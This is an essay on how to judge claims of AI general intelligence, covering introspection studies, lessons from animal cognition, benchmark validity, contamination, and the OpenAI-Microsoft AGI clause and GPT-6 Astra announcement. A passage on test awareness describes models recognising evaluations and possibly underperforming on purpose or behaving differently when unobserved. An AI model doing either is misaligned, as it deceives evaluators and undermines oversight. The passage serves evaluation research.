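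In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the injection test on models with public weights, telling the models that half of the trials would be controls. The models detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives. Macar and colleagues report that no single linear confound accounts for the detections, which counts against the simplest alternative explanations. Macar writes in a summary that the ability is absent in models with only pre-training and appears when developers train a model by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. Lindsey had also found that Claude models with only pre-training did no better than chance.

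Developers also shape how a model talks about itself at that stage, but the absence of false positives makes it unlikely that they have only taught it to sound introspective. A model that was only imitating introspection should sometimes have reported a concept when none was there. However, the experiments support only the models' reports that they detected a concept and their identification of it. Models often added that the thought felt intense or came from outside, and Lindsey warns that they may have invented such details. He also leaves open whether the models have any subjective experience.

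These models have some ability to report on their own states, but it was narrow and unreliable in the ones Lindsey tested, the latest of which was Opus 4.1. Newer models may do better. Researchers could trust the successful reports because they knew what they had injected. When a model explains how it found a proof or an enzyme, nobody has comparable knowledge of what happened inside it, so its account needs support from other evidence.

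### Using introspection to design tests

Introspective reports have helped AI researchers. Around 1960, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded students thinking aloud as they solved logic problems. The recordings suggested that people compare where they are with where they want to be and look for a step that reduces the difference. Newell and Simon built this method into a program, the General Problem Solver, and compared its steps with a student's. If the students had described their thinking wrongly, the comparison could have exposed the error.

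Examiners can use their own experience in the same way. An examiner who gets stuck on a puzzle may notice that she kept repeating the same failed move, and made progress only after she stopped to ask what she had assumed. This suggests the hypothesis that a system competent at unfamiliar tasks has to recognise when its approach is failing, and a test like the Farm Games and Battle Games, in which a player has to give up a plan that had been working. The results of such a test stand even if the examiner was wrong about her own mind, because they depend only on what the player does.

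A machine's account of itself can also suggest an experiment. When a model says it solved an ARC-AGI-3 game by treating it as the puzzle Lights Out, researchers can build a version that has the same rules but doesn't look like Lights Out. If the model then needs many more moves, the resemblance probably helped it. If it plays just as well, its explanation was probably wrong, and it may be better at unfamiliar games than that explanation suggested.

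## Making tests fair to minds unlike ours

Disguising a game to test whether a model relied on the game's resemblance to Lights Out is a control experiment. Animal psychologists have depended on such experiments for more than a century, because they too have to judge minds that cannot reliably describe themselves. They guard against two opposite errors. *Anthropomorphism* is crediting a non-human with human mental traits without enough evidence, as when someone reads a fluent medical answer and assumes that the program weighed the case as a doctor would. *Anthropocentrism* is denying that a non-human has an ability because it shows or achieves that ability differently from humans, as when an examiner fails a program for solving a geometry problem without a diagram.

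The primatologist Frans de Waal called the habit of overlooking animals' humanlike abilities "anthropodenial", a term that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn that researchers trying to avoid either this bias or its opposite, anthropomorphism, often adopt the other. Millière and Rathkopf instead follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

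### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a horse named Hans, owned by Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled 13 experts to investigate. They found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, but this did not show that Hans could count.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse Hans under different conditions. Hans still did well when someone other than his owner, von Osten, asked the questions, so he did not depend on secret signals from von Osten. He was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. Horse Journals gives 6% for questions to which von Osten did not know the answer, while other accounts give that figure for trials in which Hans could not see the questioner. Either way, Hans failed when he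 could not see someone who knew when he should stop. People were making tiny movements as his taps reached the right number, and he had learned to respond to them.

The questioners did not know they were giving Hans the answer, which is one reason Pfungst presented *Clever Hans* as a contribution to human as well as animal psychology. Hans could read posture better than the people around him, which was a real ability but not the one they thought they were testing.

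Machines can succeed in the same way. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. An examiner could expose this with Pfungst's method by adding rulers to pictures of harmless lesions and removing them from pictures of malignant ones.

### Morgan's canon

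Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a founder of the scientific study of animal minds, proposed a rule in 1894 that psychologists still call Morgan's canon. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's dog, for example, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. He had first lifted it by accident and then formed a habit, so there was no need to credit him with understanding latches.

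Most psychologists read Morgan's canon as a preference for the simplest explanation, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. If chimpanzees can reason about causes as people do, evolution needed fewer changes to produce the two species, but the chimpanzee mind is more complex. Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true.

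The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), uses the canon more modestly. If a higher and a lower process would both explain a result, the experimenter should withhold judgement and design a task that the lower process could not solve. This also works for machines. Language models can memorise text, so an examiner should give one problems that it could not have memorised before crediting it with reasoning. But there is no agreed ranking of a machine's processes from low to high. A chess program can search millions of positions, which no person could do, and it is unclear whether that is lower or higher than a grandmaster's intuition.

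### An idealised human

Morgan's canon does not prevent us from setting the standard too high. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a combination of two mistakes, defining an ability by the human level of performance and exaggerating that level.

His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees respond appropriately to what a rival can see when they compete for food, but have mostly failed in tasks that call for cooperation. Sceptics conclude that chimpanzees lack theory of mind, because the real ability would work in every kind of situation. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, concedes that people seldom use such an abstract ability in everyday life and mostly rely on more direct cues. His definition would therefore also exclude much ordinary human social understanding.

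Buckner's remedy comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. Experimenters who follow this principle must also give both groups comparable conditions. A review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch found that studies routinely compared captive chimpanzees with people living normal lives. The people dealt with members of their own species, sometimes with a parent nearby, while the chimpanzees dealt with humans. Buckner argues only that these unfair comparisons cannot show whether chimpanzees would match people under fair conditions.

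In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner complains that critics examine AI performance closely but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance they compare it with. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar tests. Linguists usually treat people's grammatical slips as irrelevant to their knowledge of the language, but may demand near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with the same knowledge. A fair examiner would give people and models the same sentences and count the errors of both, or allow both the same excuses.

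### When failure hides an ability

Such excuses rest on the distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and *competence* as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student who knows the material may perform badly. Researchers readily suspect language models of being like the cheating student, but seldom consider that they may be like the nervous one.

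Millière and Rathkopf give an example from a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, which tested whether models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". One method shows a model both sentences and asks it to answer 1 or 2. Another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, which requires no answer. Models often did better with the second method. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following the grammar, and many people speak a language well but cannot state its rules. A model that fails only the first version has failed because of a task demand that is irrelevant to the ability being tested.

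Unequal preparation can also make a test unfair. An earlier study found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the examiner allows. Researchers gave one experimental model a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few internal steps the model favoured "jars", but after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

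The danger is that a model's defenders could blame any failure on an irrelevant demand. This happened in a dispute about analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Language models did well with the normal alphabet but worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled its order. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models did badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. Researchers can test that defence by giving a model help with counting and nothing else. If it then solves the shuffled problems, its trouble was with counting.

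However, this defence weakens a claim that the model is generally intelligent. Counting may be irrelevant to analogy, but it is useful in many tasks, so a model that cannot count reliably is less general. An examiner who excludes the failure from the model's analogy results should still record it as a failure in counting.

### When an unfamiliar method works

People can also doubt a system's success because it did not do the task as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They imagine a model that adds correctly using an algorithm people do not use. They consider it competent at addition if the algorithm, unlike a lookup table such as Block's, also works for new numbers.

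Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small neural network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. The network had learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add them by combining rotations. Children do not learn addition this way, but the method gives correct answers to sums the network never saw in training. The network began to form this method while memorised answers were still interfering with it, so an examiner who looked only at its scores on new sums at that stage would have missed the competence it was acquiring.

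The inner workings of large models are hard to interpret. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a mechanism that contributes little to what a network does and read too much into it. Evidence about the mechanism therefore has to agree with how the system handles new cases. They also argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that a machine can have an ability without sharing the human version of it. This is their reply to the objection that human thought is the only proper standard because people wrote the training text.

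### Construct validity

Clever Hans's audience had a test that gave reliable results but didn't measure the ability they thought it did. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test has more construct validity if its tasks represent the whole ability, its scores predict success outside the test, and those scores correlate more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities.

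In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well AI researchers meet these conditions. They started from 46,114 papers in major conference proceedings from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced relevant benchmarks, which are tests of language models.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
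| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed. Some flaws came from convenience. School examinations that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses their questions does not test how well a model handles awkward numbers. The percentages involve some judgement, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. But this disagreement is too small to explain the gaps, especially the shortage of statistical tests.

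Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They checked whether benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", ranked the models more alike than benchmarks with different labels did. For tests of capability, they often did not. BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias tests when it was scored by accuracy. A model with a better BBQ score may therefore reason better without being less biased.

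Desai and colleagues chose the labels themselves, often from vague descriptions, so some of the confusion may come from the grouping. They also tested only tasks that a model can finish in one reply. Within those limits, a profile's separate scores for "knowledge" and "reasoning" may overlap more than they appear to.

### Measurement invariance

A test may have good construct validity for people and poor validity for machines. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that a score reflects the same ability in every group tested. For each level of ability, it requires that

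P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, machine)

On a fair test, we should expect the same score from a person and a machine of equal ability.

Suppose a law exam has ten questions that mostly require recall and ten that require applying the law to a strange case. A graduate gets seven of each right, while a model gets all ten recall questions and four of the strange cases. Both score 14, but the graduate is much better at strange cases. The total is informative for people, because those who know more law have usually practised applying it. As The Yale Review notes, human exams are based on the tacit assumption that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books.

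Psychologists check whether a test is fair to two groups by matching people on overall ability and seeing whether any question is much harder for one group. An examiner could do the same with people and models, then compare their scores using only the questions that are about equally hard for both at the same overall ability. If too few such questions remain, the examiner has to drop the single score. The examiner can instead report a score for each part of the test, or check directly whether a given score predicts the same success at real work for models as for people.

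### The g factor in language models

Desai and colleagues' overlapping rankings resemble the pattern from which psychologists infer *g*, the common factor in human intelligence tests. To extract it from a set of scores, a researcher:

1. Rescales each test so that every test has the same average and spread.
2. Calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates across the test-takers.
3. Finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between test-takers. This sum is the first principal component, a common estimate of *g*.

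If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The first principal component explains 25% of the variance in scores when four tests are unrelated, and 92.5% when every pair of tests correlates at 0.9. In people, it typically explains 40% to 60%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. Across those 19, the first component captured 90% of the variation. Part of this is only because later models are better at everything. After he removed the trend over time, 77% remained.

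He then compared models released close together, using four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With the fifth benchmark included, the share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. Each period had seven models. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise after following the same recipe.

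The evidence for a strong common factor is better than the evidence for its decline. The factor passed a statistical test in each of the first two periods. The decline between them was calculated from seven or eight models at a time, so one or two unusual models could account for much of it. Models were also nearing full marks on some of the benchmarks, and correlations tend to shrink when scores bunch together. The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for the test to apply. Krakauer says that the data suggest a second factor but don't confirm it, and that his conclusions are provisional because the samples are small.

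A strong *g* among models would also not show that any of them is generally intelligent. Step 1 removes differences in average score between tests, so if every model were excellent at mathematics and very bad at remembering the previous day, that weakness would not appear in the analysis. The first component could still capture 90% of the variance. The factor shows that a model that outscores other models on one of these benchmarks will probably outscore them on the rest, but not how it would do on tasks that none of the benchmarks contains.

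A study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a common factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in benchmark scores across 591 models. They called it general *achievement* because the benchmarks seemed to measure acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

### Questions the model has seen

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Researchers who test animals do not have this problem, because animals cannot read published studies.

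SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in public software, was a standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) summarises OpenAI's reasons. Leading models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark therefore overstated some of the models' abilities and understated others.

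Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The newer test includes private software that models are unlikely to have seen, but its tasks are also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't show how much models gain from having seen test material in training. A cleaner comparison uses questions of the same kind published before and after a model's training ended. GPT-4 did much better on programming problems published before 2021 than on later ones, according to The Yale Review.

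Another detection method is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject should help the model find the right answer, but is little help in guessing which wrong answer the question's author invented. Some commercial models filled in the missing option correctly. But according to a review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith cite, no detection method is reliable in every situation. Even if a model earned a good score on a public test without having seen the questions before, outsiders can seldom prove it.

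### Models that recognise a test

A learner driver may drive more carefully during her test than she does afterwards, because she knows she is being examined. Language models can also tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen piece of real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a small group of people and 50% for guessing.

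Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. That figure excludes any conversations in which the model noticed the test but did not mention it. Both results are for 2025 models, and later models may be better at noticing tests.

A model that recognises a test still can't do well without the skill being tested, unless it also remembers the answers. But it could deliberately do worse than it is able to, for instance if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. Test awareness is therefore mainly a reason to doubt low scores on tests of ability. When the claim is about conduct, such as whether a system follows instructions when nobody is watching, good results are more doubtful.

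Examiners can make it harder for a system to recognise that it is being tested by drawing tasks from ordinary use and removing telltale features, such as invented company names. They can also present the same task with and without these features and see whether the system behaves differently.

### Moving the goalposts

Every flaw described so far gives critics a reason to discount a machine's success, and the machine's supporters may suspect that critics would accept any reason. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter similarly argued that when a machine masters something that had seemed uniquely human, people downgrade that ability to a mechanical skill. People once treated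 chess as a stand-in for thinking, but it mattered much less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Dropping chess as a test was nevertheless reasonable. People had assumed that only a general thinker could play it so well, and Deep Blue refuted that assumption because it could do nothing else. Anyone could confirm this by giving it another task, whatever they thought of its victory. Revising a test is legitimate if there is evidence of a flaw in it besides the fact that a machine passed.

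The same rule also protects machines that fail a bad test. For a study called GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple wrote 50 new versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. All 25 models did worse on the new versions, and the researchers inferred that language models do not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which accounted for the effect in four of those eight. The paper did not retest the Apple study's other evidence against machine reasoning, which was that irrelevant details misled the models.

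A critic who rejects the test only when machines pass it, by contrast, is refusing evidence. Probability theory shows why this is inconsistent. Her present confidence that a system is general has to equal the average of what it would be after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

P(general) = P(pass) × P(general | pass) + P(fail) × P(general | fail)

Suppose she is 30% confident that the system is general, expects it to fail the test with 60% probability, and would drop to 10% confidence if it did. Then 0.30 = 0.40 × P(general | pass) + 0.60 × 0.10, so a pass would have to raise her confidence to 60%. If she says a pass would leave her at 30%, a failure must too, so she cannot cite a failure on that test as evidence.

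Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, because human intelligence arises from a complex system whose behaviour no mathematical model can adequately capture, and computers can only run mathematical models. They admit that flawed benchmarks do not prove this. They do give evidence some role, since they predict that machines will fail tests whose material developers have not seen, cannot optimise for and cannot wait out, because the testers keep renewing it. But they do not say what they would conclude if a machine kept passing such tests. If they would look for a hidden flaw each time, no test result could count against their prediction.

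To escape the charge of moving the goalposts, a critic has to commit herself before the results are known. "Better than the average human", as Aguilera Briones points out, leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what help and effort each side may use. She needs to settle those points and name a passing mark. She also has to say which discoveries would make her throw out the result, and what she will believe if the system passes and none of them turns up. She might write, for example:

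> Twenty trades are chosen at random after the system's training ends. The system and a group of adult newcomers get the same instructions and the same amount of practice. If the system matches the median newcomer in at least 16 trades, I will accept that it has general intelligence. I will discard any trade for which the examiners find that the test material leaked, whether or not the system passed.

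A critic may change her mind about what general intelligence is. Aguilera Briones suggests that the term resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one that mixes description with approval, so evidence alone may never end the argument over it. But if a machine has already met her old definition, she should say that it did and that she has since adopted a new one.

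## When the builder announces the result

Critics can settle on a definition of general intelligence after they have seen the result, and so can the company that built the system, which may gain or lose money on the verdict. For almost seven years, contracts between OpenAI and its early investor Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

### A licence that stopped at AGI

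When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that OpenAI's non-profit board decided when that had happened and that Microsoft had no say. The board therefore governed the company that would gain from declaring AGI, since OpenAI could then keep its most valuable technology or sell it to others instead of licensing it to Microsoft. The only public standard, in OpenAI's Charter, was outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and the Charter does not explain how to measure that.

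A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a more concrete condition, which they did not disclose. Willison writes that the news site The Information uncovered it in December 2024. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI, because its rights could not lapse until OpenAI could earn enough to pay it in full.

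A narrow product that sold extremely well could satisfy this condition. The threshold was also less definite than it looked. Accountants can count the profits a company has made, but its *ability* to make them has to be forecast, and the two companies had opposite interests in how optimistic that forecast was.

Under new terms that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended the companies' revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. But it would keep non-exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided, so it would have lost less from verification than under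 the earlier terms.

Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, which gave it less reason to want a no. If a yes had saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost that $1 billion but, ignoring tax, gained about $270 million in the value of its stake, for a net loss of roughly $730 million.

In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them, or give criteria for AGI. It also described no procedure, so outsiders could not know what the panel could test, how many members had to agree, or whether Microsoft could bring a case if OpenAI preferred not to declare AGI. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but Willison's history of the clause, which covers it up to its end, contains neither. If the panel had confirmed AGI, the public could not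 have known whether it had found a system that did most human work or one that could earn $100 billion.

The panel seems never to have received a declaration to verify. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applied. From then on, nobody had to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, and neither company would gain or lose anything under the contract from such a decision.

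### Musk asks a court to decide

Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI, tried to take the decision away from OpenAI's board. In February 2024 he asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, a model OpenAI was reportedly developing.

Musk argued in his complaint that the board could no longer judge fairly whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of its members left. Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new members with Microsoft's blessing, and that they lacked expertise in AI and were "ill equipped by design" to make the decision independently. If he was right, the board's incentive had shifted from declaring AGI too early to declaring it too late.

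The evidence he offered for GPT-4 was mostly exam results, such as the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. An incomplete version is arguably not yet an AGI. The researchers' statement seems to go against Microsoft's interests, since the company would lose its rights to an AGI, but Microsoft was also building GPT-4 into its office software and had reasons to praise it.

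Musk also had a stake in the outcome. He wanted the court to make OpenAI open its research to the public, which would have helped its competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI also described the suit as a contrived attempt to advance Musk's own AI business.

The first case ended without a ruling on GPT-4. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) reports that Musk withdrew it in June 2024, the day before a hearing, but kept the right to refile. He refiled in federal court that August. In the new complaint, excerpted in legalpdf's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he asked the court to find that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's next models were all AGI.

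The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint about OpenAI's change into a profit-making company. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that they answered only questions about the deadline and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict is therefore no evidence about GPT-4 in either direction.

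A court that reached the question would first have had to choose a definition of AGI. Musk's complaint describes AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and a lawyer could at least have argued that GPT-4 fitted that description. It would have been much harder to argue that GPT-4 outperformed people at most paid work.

### What Brockman said in September 2026

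The clause had been gone for four months when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman made claims of varying strength. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes the strongest, "I think we're there", and his remark that readers should decide for themselves. He also said that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this model.

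When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in OpenAI's launch materials. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have obliged OpenAI to put its case to the panel.

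Brockman did mention one outside check, by the US government, which looked at Astra before its release and, he said, did not ask for any changes. The Next Web points out that the check was voluntary and that the government had no power to approve or refuse the model, so the lack of requested changes is not approval, let alone a finding of AGI.

Other senior people at OpenAI sounded different. Days before the launch, Altman had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best. Gizmodo reports that he had called it "not a super useful term" earlier in the year, and suggests that he was playing down competitors' progress at the time. In July, however, he said he believed "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict or control. These statements are compatible if he thinks the technology is extraordinary but the term is useless. In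 that case, OpenAI's president had just made the company's biggest claim using a term that Altman considers useless.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more cautious. In an essay published with the release, he wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. His remark is about how humanlike a system is, and a system could be generally competent without being humanlike, but the remark still doesn't support Brockman's claim.

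### Endorsement and objections

Jensen Huang, who declared on 7 September that AGI had arrived, runs Nvidia, which supplied the more than 100,000 chips OpenAI used to train Astra. According to Tom's Hardware, he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. If he was right then, Astra did not bring it about. Business Today reports that Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people credited Astra, its predecessor or its successor with starting it. No test of Astra could disprove that statement, because it would still be true if the next model were the first AGI.

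Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian researchers who gave different reasons for doubt. One of them, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is easier to check than Brockman's claim, since anyone with access to Astra can look for such tasks. Finding a few would refute the claim that Astra matches all human mental abilities, but not the weaker claim that it matches almost all of them.

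Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. She asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", at what tasks, and with what tools. She therefore does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI. Her argument justifies a slightly different conclusion, that nobody has established that it has, because a term this unclear can't be used to rule AGI out either.

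Gary Marcus, by contrast, applied a definition. He published ten conditions for AGI and judged that Astra met only one or two. People can dispute his list, but it shows what he thinks is missing.

Other researchers questioned the figures OpenAI released with Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that after the launch, OpenAI changed the published rate at which Astra invents facts from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. A draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, while the live page gave 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, called this "benchmaxxing", which means running a test repeatedly with small changes to find the highest score.

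The second revision may be innocent. Both figures are among the six that ARC Prize measured in the Provider Adapter, so OpenAI may have just switched to the better one. Reporting the best of six runs overstates a model's performance, but only slightly here, because all six were above 96%. The change to the rate of invented facts is harder to excuse, because a rate of 2.0% would have made Astra look twice as reliable as it does at the figure OpenAI went back to.

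### How much an interested claim is worth

An interested party gains if other people believe what it says. Brockman is one because of his position at OpenAI. That affects how much anyone can learn from the fact that he called Astra an AGI, but not whether the claim is true, which depends on what Astra can do and on how AGI is defined.

The ratio used earlier for test results also applies to announcements. Suppose a builder with an AGI has a 90% chance of announcing one, and a builder without an AGI has a 60% chance, because the announcement attracts customers and investors either way. The announcement then multiplies the odds of AGI by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. Someone who was 20% confident beforehand should now be about 27% confident.

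An announcement is stronger evidence when it comes from a party that loses by making it. If Microsoft had stated in early 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, it would have been arguing against its own exclusive rights. If the probability of Microsoft saying so was 50% when the claim was true and 2% when it was false, the statement would multiply the odds by 25 and raise the same observer's confidence from 20% to about 86%. These probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two cases comes from what the speaker stands to lose, and it would remain large under many other choices of numbers.

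When a builder is eager to announce an AGI, its silence is also evidence that it doesn't have one. In the first example, a builder with an AGI stays silent 10% of the time and one without an AGI 40% of the time, so silence divides the odds by four and lowers 20% confidence to about 6%. Until April 2026 OpenAI had a contractual reason to declare AGI and did not, which suggests it did not think it could persuade a panel. But this evidence is weaker than the calculation implies, because OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid a dispute with Microsoft, which ran its computers and had just agreed to sell it another $250 billion of cloud services.

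Huang's endorsement adds less than a second announcement normally would, because he was responding to the same release and he too gains if people believe the claim. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.5 is valid only if the two speakers reached their verdicts independently. Marcus's "no" is also weak evidence by itself, since someone known for doubting claims of AGI will probably doubt the next one too. The useful part of his response is the list of conditions.

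The best reason to trust a builder's claim is that builders know their system better than anyone else. They have seen its training data and unpublished results, and they know how often a task failed before it worked in a demonstration. This knowledge should make them more likely to claim success when they have succeeded, but it doesn't make them less likely to claim it when they haven't, unless they care more about being accurate than being believed. If this knowledge settled the matter, the insiders who share it should also agree, but OpenAI's president, chief executive and chief scientist did not all describe Astra the same way. When private knowledge does support a claim, the builder can publish the results behind it so that others can judge them for themselves.

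A builder caught making a false claim may also lose its customers' trust, but this risk deters only claims that could be plainly false. "Astra will do the work of any accountant without supervision" is such a claim, since firms would soon find out whether it was true. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left the verdict to his audience and to hindsight. If Astra looks ordinary in a few years, he can say that the era began with the next model.

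## What independent verification requires

Brockman told people to decide for themselves whether Astra is an AGI, but few of them were in a position to do so. The following argument explains why:

1. Testing whether a new system has general intelligence takes access to the system and technical expertise.
2. Most people who have both work for builders, or for builders' funders, rivals or customers.
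3. An interest in the verdict can influence which test someone chooses, the conditions of the test and the pass mark.
4. So the verdict of these people alone cannot settle whether the system is an AGI.

Even if they are right, everyone else needs a further reason to believe them.

### How far the premises hold

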